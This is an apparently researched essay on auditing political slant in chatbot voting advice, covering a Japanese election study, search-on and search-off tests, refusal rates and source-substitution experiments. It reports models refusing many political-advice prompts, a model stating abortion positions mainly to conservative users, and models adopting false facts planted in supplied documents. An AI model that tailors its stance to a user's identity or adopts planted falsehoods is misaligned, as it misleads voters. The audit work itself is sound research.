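Each prompt described a fictional voter by gender, region and urban or rural home, and most prompts added one opinion on one issue. The opinions covered 12 issues, including nuclear power and defense spending, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each. A control prompt contained no opinion. All the prompts were in Japanese, listed the same 11 parties and told the model to search the web.

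Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 of these queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which they count as separate models. One version of Grok searched only the web, and the other also searched X.

Gender, the strongest demographic factor, changed the rate at which the models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by at most 7 percentage points. Opinions had much larger effects. Support for amending the constitution raised LDP recommendations by 50 to 68 points compared with the control prompt, and opposition raised recommendations of the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 points.

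On average across the published estimates for all 12 issues, a left-leaning opinion raised the share of Communist recommendations by 29 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini, 48 for Gemini, 53 for GPT-5 Mini and about 60 for both versions of Grok.

Matching voters to parties by policy doesn't explain why the models chose the Communist Party so often. Miyazaki and Hall compared the parties' manifestos and their answers to a newspaper questionnaire. On every issue where the Communist Party took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same position, most often the Social Democratic Party.

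The clearest mismatch between party positions and model recommendations is on China. The Communist Party answered "neither" when asked whether it favored stronger ties, while the Social Democrats agreed. Yet a voter who wanted cooperation with China was 60 points more likely to get a Communist recommendation from GPT-5 Mini, and 42 points more likely to get one from Gemini. One guess is that the models, or the pages they found, associate a communist party with a communist government.

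### The case for blaming the sources

Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the information available to the models. The Communist Party runs a completely open website, which includes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*. The party's site was the second most cited domain for GPT-5 Mini and for the web-only version of Grok, and the third most cited for the version that also searched X. Party websites, mainly this one, were the most common type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 12.9% for national newspapers.

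Many newspapers restrict AI companies' crawlers. In 2025 the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association called on AI companies to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists programs that should not collect its pages, and noted that major newspapers had already put such barriers in place. Two of them, the Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei, have sued the AI search company Perplexity, as Hall (2026) notes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. If these barriers keep models from reading independent reporting while party websites stay open, the pages models can still find will be more partisan.

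Miyazaki and Hall also tested whether four models could tell news media from public relations. They asked each model to label 30 web addresses, 100 times with search on and 100 times with search off. The models labeled newspapers and broadcasters correctly almost every time, but sometimes labeled a party's news page as news media. Turning search on did not consistently help. Calling *Akahata* news media isn't plainly wrong, since it publishes news articles and signed editorials under a newspaper masthead.

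This evidence makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that the pages changed the recommendations. A model that was already going to recommend the Communist Party would naturally link to the party's website in support, so the recommendation could have led to the citations. The labeling test shows how a model describes an address when asked, which may have little to do with how it uses the page.

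Grok fits the explanation poorly because it showed the largest shift towards the Communist Party, even though national newspapers were the most common type of source for both versions. They appeared in 48.0% of answers from the web-only version and 41.2% from the other. The web-only version cited Nikkei more than any other site, so the barriers had not kept newspapers out of its results. Miyazaki and Hall write that the citation patterns describe each model's sources "rather than explain cross-model differences in recommendation outcomes".

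The two versions of Grok give better evidence because they use the same model and differ only in where they search. Adding X as a search source changed no party's overall share by more than 2 points. Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, gained 1.9 points, while the LDP lost 1.4 and the Communist Party lost 1.0. Miyazaki and Hall call this a modest shift to the left, which is contrary to the common American view that content on X leans right.

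The effects of single issues changed more than the overall shares did. Adding X cut the effect of opposing nuclear power on Communist recommendations from 0.91 to 0.67, and raised the effect of wanting married couples to be able to keep separate surnames from 0.28 to 0.46. Changes like these roughly cancelled out across the 12 issues, so the average effect stayed at about 0.60. What Grok searched affected its recommendations, but not consistently in one direction.

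### The results without search

If the models needed the party's website to reach their recommendations, switching search off should remove most of the effect. Miyazaki and Hall tested this after the election, on March 17, by giving four leading models a smaller version of the experiment, and reported the results in the paper's supplement. The effect of a left-leaning opinion on Communist recommendations was 0.56 with search and 0.60 without for GPT-5.4, 0.43 and 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.46 and 0.40 for Grok 4.20. The supplement mislabels these proportions as percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so often without search that its result was unusable.

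A retest on March 11 covered the four models from the main study, using only the web-search version of Grok. Without search, the effect was stable or slightly larger for GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. It weakened substantially for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not disappear.

In five of the seven models with usable results, the pull towards the Communist Party was about as strong without search, so live access to the party's website can't be necessary for it in those models. The supplement describes the pattern as "a structural feature of these models" and not a response to the election or to web search. The abstract, however, attributes the pattern to the information environment, and Hall's essay doesn't mention the search-off results. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), goes further and states that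 the results "are driven by which sources models can access".

That explanation may still be partly right for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since search strengthened the effect in both. GPT-5 Mini also relied on party websites more than the other models did. There is no comparable evidence for Gemini, which included links in only 0.1% of its answers.

The open website could also have influenced the other five models earlier, during pretraining. A site that allows crawlers can end up in pretraining data as easily as in a search index, and a newspaper that blocks them may be missing from both. In that case, the information environment did produce the slant, but during training, before anyone asked a question. Opening the newspapers to search tools might then do little to change an already trained model's recommendations. The search-off test can't detect this, because it removes the pages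 from the context but leaves what the model learned from them in its weights.

Other explanations also fit. Fine-tuning may have affected how the models match opinions to parties, or the Communist Party may be the party that writing about Japan most often connects with left-wing views. A general preference for far-left parties is less likely, given results from Germany. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 German voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, compared with about 20% for a formula that matched voters to parties using expert ratings. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. One explanation they suggest is that the AfD appears more often in the training data. They did not compare answers with search on and off, so they could not tell where the bias came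 from.

A model may use the pages it retrieves and still get the same score with search on and off. GPT-5.4 might rely on retrieved pages when it has them and on what it learned in training when it doesn't, and recommend the same party in both cases. To find out whether the pages influenced the recommendation, an auditor would have to change them and see whether the recommendation changed.

### When the model refuses

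Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of the 100 prompts without search. Miyazaki and Hall rightly left its estimates out, because four answers are almost no evidence of what the model would have recommended in the other 96 cases. The main study's prompt told the model to search the web and check the latest news. If the search-off prompt kept that instruction, the model may have sensibly refused because it could not do what was asked. This is another reason to use an instruction that makes sense in every condition.

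Less extreme refusal rates are easier to overlook. Without search, Claude Opus 4.6 refused every control prompt and answered every prompt that contained an opinion. Its effect of 0.42 therefore combines the opinion's influence on whether Claude answered with its influence on which party Claude named. With search on, Claude answered some of the control prompts, so its effect of 0.43 has a slightly different baseline.

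In the main study, GPT-5 Mini refused 55.3% of the control prompts and recommended the LDP for 4.6%, or about 10% of those it answered. If it had answered every prompt, the LDP's share could have been anywhere from 4.6% (if it recommended the party for none of the refused prompts) to 59.9% (if it did so for all of them). An auditor can report this range for each condition. If the ranges with search on and off overlap widely, the test hasn't shown that search changed the recommendations.

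Refusals can also favor one side. GPT-5 Mini refused 21.1% of prompts with a right-leaning opinion and 16.4% of those with a left-leaning one. Timoneda found a larger difference in 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which a scripted user revealed a political identity before asking a question. Claude Opus 4.8 stated a position on abortion to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never to anyone else. If search made a model like this answer liberal users more often, its average slant could change even though its position on abortion had not.

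The comparison can be limited to questions the model answered both with and without search. This removes the effect of questions it answered only with search, but the remaining questions may be unusually easy or uncontroversial.

The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a refusal. Miyazaki and Hall looked for a party name at the start of each answer. They counted a named party followed by a disclaimer as a recommendation, and an apology followed by a list of suitable parties as a refusal. Timoneda also counted an answer as a refusal if it discussed the issue without taking a position. Search may well encourage that kind of answer by giving the model more arguments to summarize, so the definition could change the measured effect of search.

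### What the model knows, and when

Switching search off removes recent facts along with any slant in the sources. The Centrist Reform Coalition, one of the eleven parties in the Japanese study, formed shortly before the election when two older parties merged. Claude and the OpenAI and Google models had training cutoffs between October 2023 and August 2025, so without search their only information about the coalition was its name in the prompt. That would have given them little basis for recommending it to a left-leaning voter, and they may sometimes have recommended older parties such as the Communists instead. This could keep the Communist effect high without search for reasons unrelated to the models' political slant.

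An auditor can reduce this problem by putting the same short, neutral fact sheet in the prompt in every condition. For the Japanese election, it could list each party's answers to the newspaper questionnaire. The model would then have the basic facts even with search off, so any remaining difference would be more likely to come from the retrieved pages. The fact sheet could itself change the answers, so the results would describe a model that has been given the parties' positions.

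Events between runs cause a similar problem. The LDP won by a landslide in February, as Yamamura and Todo (2026) describe in *Voter Switching and Policy Preferences*. Models with search could find that result in March, but most models without search could not have had it in their training data. Grok 4.20 may be an exception, because xAI released it in February and has not disclosed its training cutoff.

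For the four models from the main study, Miyazaki and Hall's key comparison is between answers with search on before the election and answers with search off after it. This changes both the date and the search setting. They also include a cleaner comparison within March 11, which keeps the date fixed.

With search on, results can depend heavily on the date. A right-leaning opinion in the prompt lowered the share of GPT-5 Mini's answers recommending the Communist Party by 6 percentage points before the election and by 25 points on March 11, after it. A share can't fall below zero, so the model must have recommended the party in at least a quarter of the control prompts on March 11, up from 7.3% before the election. Without search, the opinion's effect that day was close to zero. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the change to what the model found online after the vote.

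The main result, the effect of a left-leaning opinion, is the party's share among left-leaning prompts minus its share among control prompts. A higher control share therefore makes the effect smaller even if the recommendations for left-leaning prompts stay the same.

### Only four control answers

The March 17 comparison used 100 prompts per condition for each model: 48 with a left-leaning opinion, 48 with a right-leaning one and 4 controls. The difference between 0.56 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4 is about two of the 48 answers to prompts with a left-leaning opinion. The four controls are a bigger weakness, because one different answer can move an effect by 0.25.

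This may explain an odd result for Grok 4.20. A right-leaning opinion appeared to lower its LDP recommendations by 0.33 with search and raise them by 0.29 without. The published figures would fit three of the four controls naming the LDP with search and only one naming it without. The LDP's share among right-leaning prompts would then have been about 0.42 with search and 0.54 without, a much smaller difference than the reversed sign suggests.

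The Communist result is more reliable, because the party's share among left-leaning prompts must be at least as large as the effect. So without search, GPT-5.4 recommended the Communist Party for at least 60% of left-leaning prompts, regardless of the results for the controls. But two sets of 48 answers could differ by up to about 20 points by chance. The test can therefore rule out search as the main cause of GPT-5.4's pattern, but it can't rule out that search contributed 10 or 15 points.

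To measure a difference in a party's share to within 5 points, an auditor needs about 770 answers per condition, assuming that the answers are independent and the share is near 50%. The March 11 run came closer to that number, with 528 left-leaning prompts and 44 controls per model and condition, so it deserves more weight than the comparison of leading models. In that run, search made a difference for two of the four models.

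### Searches that leave no trace

A search-off test works only if the auditor knows whether the model searched. The links in an answer don't reliably show this. Miyazaki and Hall, for example, conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved content but rarely displayed the web addresses.

In the fact-checking study by DeVerna and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash also displayed almost no links, yet it scored lower with search than without, so enabling search apparently changed its answers. If the developer interface records each search, an auditor should count those records instead of links. If it doesn't, the auditor can ask the model about an event after its training cutoff. A correct answer suggests that the model searched, but a model can also search and still answer wrongly.

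The same study shows why the model version has to match. GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher with search, but OpenAI supplied search through a separate model released eight months after the ordinary one. The 0.35 therefore includes the effects of any other differences between the two models.

Many tests of voting advice use only one search setting or don't report which they used. In a study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models on Danish politics using only what the models had learned in training. The models disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance. Some never gave the Conservatives or Venstre, both established parties, as their first choice. These results describe the models' own slant, and a Dane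 using a chatbot with search might get different recommendations.

Tests of consumer products can have the opposite problem. For *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini before Hungary's 2026 election. When researchers gave ChatGPT views that matched those of Tisza, the main opposition party, and asked for voting advice, it never recommended Tisza, and every answer discussed parties that weren't running.

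Old training data or a search that returned old pages could explain these errors. Liberties did not report whether the products had searched, and its 200 answers cover only one setting. Repeating the prompts through the developer interface, with search first disabled and then required, would show whether search reduced the errors or added to them.

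## Changing the sources while the question stays fixed

A search-off test may not show whether the retrieved pages influenced an answer. An auditor can test this directly with source substitution, which means changing one thing about the documents while keeping the question fixed. If the answers then shift more than they do between identical runs, the change caused the shift.

| What the auditor changes | What stays the same | What a shift in the answers measures |
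|---|---|---|
| Outlet names | The text of each document | The influence of who published a document |
| Text | The outlet names | The influence of a document's content |
| Mix of viewpoints | The number and layout of documents | The model's sensitivity to the balance of its documents |
| Whole corpus | The retriever and the model | The combined influence of what the collection contains and what the retriever picks from it |

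The auditor changes the names, the text or the mix by putting chosen documents straight into the context. Replacing the corpus gives the retriever a different collection of documents to choose from, so the result also depends on how the retriever ranks them.

### Text and outlet name in a two-by-two design

Ordinary search results can't separate an article's text from its outlet's name, because left-leaning articles mostly appear in left-leaning outlets. A two-by-two design adds the two missing combinations. Suppose an auditor gives a model one article on the minimum wage at a time and calculates the slant score of its answers, with these invented results:

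| | Left-leaning outlet's name | Right-leaning outlet's name |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning text | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Right-leaning text | +0.40 | +0.20 |

Replacing the left-leaning text with the right-leaning one moves the answers by 0.90 under the left-leaning outlet's name and by 0.50 under the other name. The average, 0.70, is the main effect of the text. Changing the name moves the answers 0.20 to the right when the text leans left and 0.20 to the left when the text leans right, so the main effect of the name is zero. The name still matters, because the text moves the answers 0.40 more under the left-leaning outlet's name than under the other, a difference called the interaction.

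A model would produce this pattern if it treated the left-leaning outlet as more reliable and so gave extra weight to whatever appeared there. If it instead used the outlet's name as a cue for which side to favor, its answers would move toward the outlet's side regardless of what the text contained, and the name would have a main effect. An auditor who reports only main effects would miss the effect of treating one outlet as more reliable.

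Some experiments need only one column of the table. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) presents each factual question once with no source, once with a verified source that endorses the correct answer, and once with the same source endorsing the wrong answer in the same words. It then counts how often a model that was right without a source switches to the wrong answer.

### Which of two articles a model cites

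In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of design to real news. They used AllSides, an American website that groups coverage of the same event by political lean. For each of 1,340 questions, they paired a left-leaning and a right-leaning passage from 2024 about the same event. The passages averaged about 89 words and came from 169 outlets. GPT-4o wrote the questions so that either passage could answer them.

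Five models answered each question from both passages and had to cite just one. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, repeated the whole experiment five times, and summarized the citations in a Citation Preference Index (CPI):

CPI = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100

A positive CPI means the model cited left-leaning articles more often, so its sign is the reverse of the slant score's. All five models had a positive CPI, from 4.97 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 10.64 for Qwen 2.5 14B, which means left-leaning articles received between 52.5% and 55.3% of the citations.

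Dai and colleagues then removed the outlet names, and in another run swapped them, so that the left-leaning article carried the right-leaning outlet's name and the reverse. If the effects of the text and the name add, the score with the original names is the text's effect plus the name's, and the score with swapped names is the text's effect minus the name's. Half the sum of the two scores is then the text's effect, and half their difference is the name's. The last two columns below show these values, calculated from the published scores.

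| Model | Original names | Names removed | Names swapped | Pull of the text | Pull of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | −0.74 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | −4.72 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | −2.75 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | −3.28 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

The scores with names removed are within about one point of the calculated pull of the text, so adding the pull of the name to the pull of the text is a reasonable approximation. The name clearly outweighs the text for Llama and both Qwen models, but only narrowly for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-4o, the text has nearly twice the pull of the name, and the model still cited left-leaning articles more often after the swap. The paper's title is therefore too strong for GPT-4o, the most capable model in the study.

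The pull of the text may not be political either. GPT-4o identified an article's lean correctly 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name, but only 64% from the text, where guessing would give 50%. The left-leaning articles may have answered the questions a little better. Human reviewers judged the two articles equally relevant for 94% of 50 sampled questions, but 50 questions are too few to rule out a small advantage. A pull of 5 corresponds to only 2.5 percentage points of citations.

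Six ordinary retrievers that ranked the same articles scored between −2.84 and 1.64, so the larger preference seems to arise when a language model chooses what to cite. CPI measures which outlets get the credit and the readers, and a preference there may not slant the answer. For example, when the question is how many jobs the US economy added in December, the passages from CNN Business and Fox Business both report 216,000, so the answer is the same whichever one the model cites.

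The wording of the question mattered more than the names did. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 6.81 to 19.43 when GPT-4o wrote each question from the left-leaning article alone, and fell to −13.12 when the questions came from the right-leaning article. Some of this shift is probably because each question was more relevant to the article it was written from.

Dai and colleagues' figures for right-leaning questions don't fully support their conclusion that outlet names have the same effect whatever the question's lean. Swapping the names should have moved citations to the right, but it moved them to the left for GPT-4o mini (from −13.12 to −9.95) and Llama (from −17.86 to −10.50). These two models may have favored outlets that seemed to suit the person asking, which would fit what Törnberg and Schimmel found about survey answers.

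Asking the models to be fair moved their citations further left in nearly every case. One instruction told them to keep the answer and citations unbiased and free of stereotypes, and another told them to analyze each document's political bias first. The gaps between the original, removed and swapped conditions stayed about the same, so the instructions seem to have increased the leftward lean even when the models saw no outlet names. Greater reliance on those names therefore can't be the whole explanation.

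### Outlet names in newer models

Dai and colleagues tested models from 2024. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of 12 models, including the somewhat newer GPT-4.1 Mini. For each of 3,855 events on AllSides, a model saw one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article and picked one. Most of the larger models passed over right-leaning articles even without outlet names, and showing the names widened the gap. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices shifted with them, though the smallest models barely reacted. Telling the models not to favor any outlet again did little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

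*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on searches for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers paired items that met the same requirements, one from a site the model usually favored and one from a site it usually avoided. They swapped the site labels and showed each pair in both orders. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same item more often when it carried the favored site's label, by 27 percentage points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. The difference was positive for all 12 models in all three areas, though not always statistically significant. Newer models still respond to source labels, but these results don't show whether they still favor left-leaning news outlets.

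Song and colleagues also found a likely reason for part of the effect. When a request specified a price and the listings didn't show one, models sometimes justified their choice on the grounds that the favored retailer is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings made all five models tested choose the favored retailer less often, by 3 to 28 points. Outlet names may similarly matter less when a model can read full news articles instead of 89-word excerpts, which leave a lot out.

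Telling the models that the retailer had no bearing on price had almost no effect, but saying that the less favored retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. This second instruction only replaces one assumption with another, and a deployer would first have to know which source the model disfavors.

### When a name matters for some texts and not for others

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, show that the effect of naming an author can depend strongly on the text. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten attributions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The attributions included no author, "a person", a person from France, China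 or the United States, and several language models.

When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. Agreement by DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, fell by about 6 points across all topics, but by 24 points for statements on international relations. Grok 2's agreement with those statements fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3. The researchers saw no such drop on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements on the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese author.

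DeepSeek scored a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's score for a statement supporting universal health care fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American. Germani and Spitale suggest that models treat people as likely to share their government's position and give lower scores to statements that don't fit.

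Swapping outlet names in a test creates the same kind of mismatch. If a model gives less weight to a conservative argument under a progressive magazine's name, the cause may be the magazine itself or the mismatch between the magazine and the argument. The ratings measure agreement with a statement, so they also can't show how much an attribution would slant a written answer.

### Changing the mix of viewpoints

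*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) varied the balance of arguments supplied to models. It used 107 disputed questions from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, with about 500 arguments for each side. Models answered under four conditions: with no arguments supplied, with arguments from one side, with a 3-to-1 mix, and with an equal mix. Five models answered all the questions, and four others answered only the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

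Every model changed its position on many issues. Asked about removing historic statues without seeing any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly. It supported removal every time when it saw only arguments in favor, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when it saw only arguments against. When three of the four arguments favored removal, it supported removal 93.3% of the time, but when three of the four were against, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time. Both figures would have been about 75% if its answers had matched the mix of arguments. The mixed conditions show that Haiku gave more weight to arguments for removal, which a test with search off would have missed.

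Some responses were even less linear. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, when it saw only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favor cut the share of negative verdicts to 6.7%.

Models occasionally shifted in the opposite direction from the arguments they were given. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favorable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one. Refusals mostly explain why Claude Opus 4 seemed to do the same on 26 issues. It declined 83.3% of questions on gun control when given no arguments, and such refusals disappeared once it was given any, even a balanced set.

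Triedman and Shmatikov also combine the results into an "open-mindedness" score, on which Grok 3 ranked highest. The score counts a shift only when the model's most common answer changes sides, so a fall in support from 95% to 55% adds nothing to it. An auditor estimating the sensitivity s should therefore use the underlying shares.

Counting documents on each side can also mislead if some repeat each other. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and organizations. The tables came from fictional sources, so the models could not rely on memory of either the facts or the sources. Most models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 favored it over the government's, even though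 the second copy added no new source. When two users shared a single table, the models kept favoring the government.

Repeated text swayed the models regardless of how many people were behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but often wasn't enough. Many news sites publish the same agency report almost word for word, so an auditor should remove near-duplicates before comparing one mix of sources with another.

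### Replacing the whole corpus

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) built a corpus of 64,142 sentences that pairs each stereotype with a counter-stereotype. For example, a sentence claiming that women can't drive is matched with one claiming that men can't. The retriever picked ten sentences from the stereotyped set, the counter-stereotyped set or the full collection.

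The models then answered questions such as which of two people who arrived late, a man and a woman, was the secretary. The question doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones.

On gender, all 16 models scored higher with the stereotyped set than with no documents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the slant of the documents is the main cause and that the counter-stereotyped set lowered every model's score, but their figures show three exceptions to the second claim. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.1 without documents, 9.7 with the stereotyped set, 7.2 with the full collection and 4.8 with the counter-stereotyped set.

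The midpoint between the two opposing sets is also 7.2. For o4-mini, about 5.1 points of the 7.6-point rise occurred with documents of either kind, and only about 2.4 came from their direction. Reading about gender stereotypes, even reversed ones, may make the model more likely to treat gender as relevant. By the same calculation, direction accounts for most of the rise in Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the conclusion holds better for some models than others.

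The retriever also affected the results. A keyword retriever returned slightly fewer stereotyped sentences from the full collection than an embedding model did (46% versus 49%), yet GPT-3.5 scored 17.4 with the keyword retriever and 11.3 with the embedding model. An auditor who replaces a corpus should therefore save what the retriever returned, because the collection's makeup doesn't fully predict the effect. Zhang and colleagues found much smaller effects when the question contained enough information to determine the answer.

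### When documents contradict the model's memory

Research on factual questions has used substitution for longer, to test whether a model follows a document or its own memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a document and the model's memory from conflicts between documents and conflicts within the memory itself, where the model's answer changes when the question is reworded.

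In an influential early study, Longpre and colleagues (2021) used entity substitution, replacing the correct answer in a passage with an incorrect one. Models of the time still answered from memory in about 47% of cases, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata explains the difference by noting that after a bare substitution, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it directly, and the two studies also used different models.

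He tested what decides the outcome in newer models, using 450 questions that mostly concerned films and other creative works. Given one false sentence before the question, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, these figures fell to 84.0% and 85.1%. In that case the subject's fame made a difference, and GPT-5.5 gave up its answer 94.6% of the time on obscure subjects but 71.0% on well-known ones.

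The prompt's instruction mattered most. In a separate test with 100 questions, all five models followed the false document every time when told to use only the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false document 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

Disputed policy questions differ from these because the model has no single correct answer to remember, and the documents usually disagree with each other. Some of the factors may still apply. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) reports that answers about COVID-19 treatments took on the ideology of the retrieved texts, and did so more strongly when the prompt described that ideology.

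Jeripity Venkata also cites studies in which models given conflicting passages favored the one that matched their memory. If the same is true of opinions, a balanced set of documents won't produce a balanced answer, because the model will favor the documents that match its own slant. That would fit the results of Kim and colleagues' political test, in which most of the models still leaned left when their documents were balanced.

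### How a substitution can mislead

After an edit, the old outlet's name may survive in the web address or in a quotation. Abbas and colleagues had a similar problem with titles they had left unedited. Song and colleagues compared hidden and visible sources in 11 models. In nine of them, web addresses alone accounted for over 80% of the effect of showing the source, so removing names from the text but leaving the addresses would have changed little.

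To check the edited documents for traces of their source, an auditor can ask a separate model to guess each document's original outlet or that outlet's lean. The model should do no better than chance. If familiar people or places reveal the source, the auditor can replace them too. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces 14 types of detail, including people, places, dates and numbers, while keeping the document's structure and the question the same.

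Different labels for the same outlet can also produce different results. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was labeled with its name, but only 53% when it was labeled with its X handle. A test should use the kind of label the real system shows the model.

Implausible edits make a model appear to rely on its memory more than it does. Some of the random substitutions in Jeripity Venkata's test said that the father of the American senator Rand Paul was an Assyrian king, and that *Breaking Bad* was directed by a man who had died decades before it was made. When he repeated the analysis without the 60 questions on which Llama 4 Maverick had resisted a single false sentence, whatever the reason, the effect of fame on that model fell by about half. An auditor can ask people who don't know the purpose of the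 test to rate each edited document's plausibility, then leave out the documents with low ratings.

For outlet names, the matching check is to swap the names of two outlets on the same political side. This changes the name on each source without attaching it to an opinion that outlet would be unlikely to publish. If the answers shift as much as they do when the two outlets are on opposite sides, the outlets' lean isn't the reason.

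Rewriting an article can change a model's response even if the facts and the lean stay the same. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) rewrote 50 real entertainment articles in the style of hard news and asked models whether each version was real or fake. GPT-5.2 called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five originals and five rewrites fake, but its verdict changed on six articles. An auditor who rewrites an article to lean the other way should therefore also rewrite it without changing its lean, and compare the model's responses to the two rewrites. Comparing them article by article will catch changes that cancel out in the totals.

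A model may also detect the substitution, as one did in the tests by Abbas and colleagues. The original may have appeared in its pretraining data, or the model may recognize that an outlet would never publish such a piece. Dai and colleagues reduced the risk of familiar articles by using news from 2024, after most of their models' reported training cutoffs, and Schuster and colleagues avoided it by using fictional material.

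The auditor can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether each document looks altered. The answers mean little unless the auditor also asks about unedited documents, because a model that flags every document will flag the edited ones too. If the model flags edited documents more often than unedited ones, the auditor should report the results with and without the flagged edited documents.

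Finally, quality and relevance may change along with slant. If one side's article is well reported and the other's is thinly reported, the difference will produce a shift that looks political. To control for this, Song and colleagues had a judge model check each item against the requirements in the request, without telling it where the item came from. The model's verdicts agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. They then compared only items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. For news, an auditor could list the facts needed to answer the question and pair articles that contain the same ones.

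The same method shows how much a site's name can outweigh an item's quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time, at the median, when it came from a favored site and the better item came from an avoided one. This fell to 19% when both sites were neutral and 2% when the favored and avoided sites were swapped.

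The documents' relevance to the questions can hide an effect as well as create one. In a Chinese version of Zhang and colleagues' test, stereotyped documents did not raise the bias score for one set of questions about religion. Christians were the target in 81.5% of those questions, but only about 9% of the stereotyped documents were about Christians.

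## Finding out why those sources were retrieved

Source substitution can show that left-leaning documents moved an answer to the left, but not why the model retrieved those documents. The model may have written a query that mostly matches left-leaning pages, or opened the left-leaning pages from a balanced list of results. In either case, the slant would count as inherited even though the model caused it. The search engine could also have ranked one side higher, or one side could have published more.

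### Logging and replaying a search

To tell these causes apart, an auditor logs, for each answer, the queries the model wrote, the results it received, the pages it opened and the pages it cited. The auditor then reruns parts of the process, changing one thing each time. Some reruns use a plain search engine, which returns links without an AI-written answer.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
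| The model's queries and neutral queries, both in the same plain search engine | The wording of the model's queries |
| The same queries in the model's search tool and in a plain search engine | The index and ranking behind the tool |
| The pages the model opened and the full list of results | The model's choice of pages |
| One model answering from its own documents and from another model's | The effect of the documents on the answer |
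| Two models answering from the same documents | The effect of the model that writes the answer |

Suppose a model searches through an ordinary engine, and an auditor calculates the slant score of the documents at each stage for a set of minimum-wage questions. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Documents | Slant | Change | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad sample of what exists on the subject | −0.10 | −0.10 | Supply |
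| Results for neutral queries | −0.20 | −0.10 | Ranking |
| Results for the model's queries | −0.45 | −0.25 | Query wording |
| Pages the model opened | −0.60 | −0.15 | Choice of pages |

The model's queries and choices account for 0.40 of the 0.60, or two-thirds. If the model's sensitivity is 0.6, the inherited slant of its answers is 0.6 × −0.60, or −0.36, and its queries and choices account for −0.24 of that. An auditor who looked only at the opened pages would attribute all −0.36 to the web.

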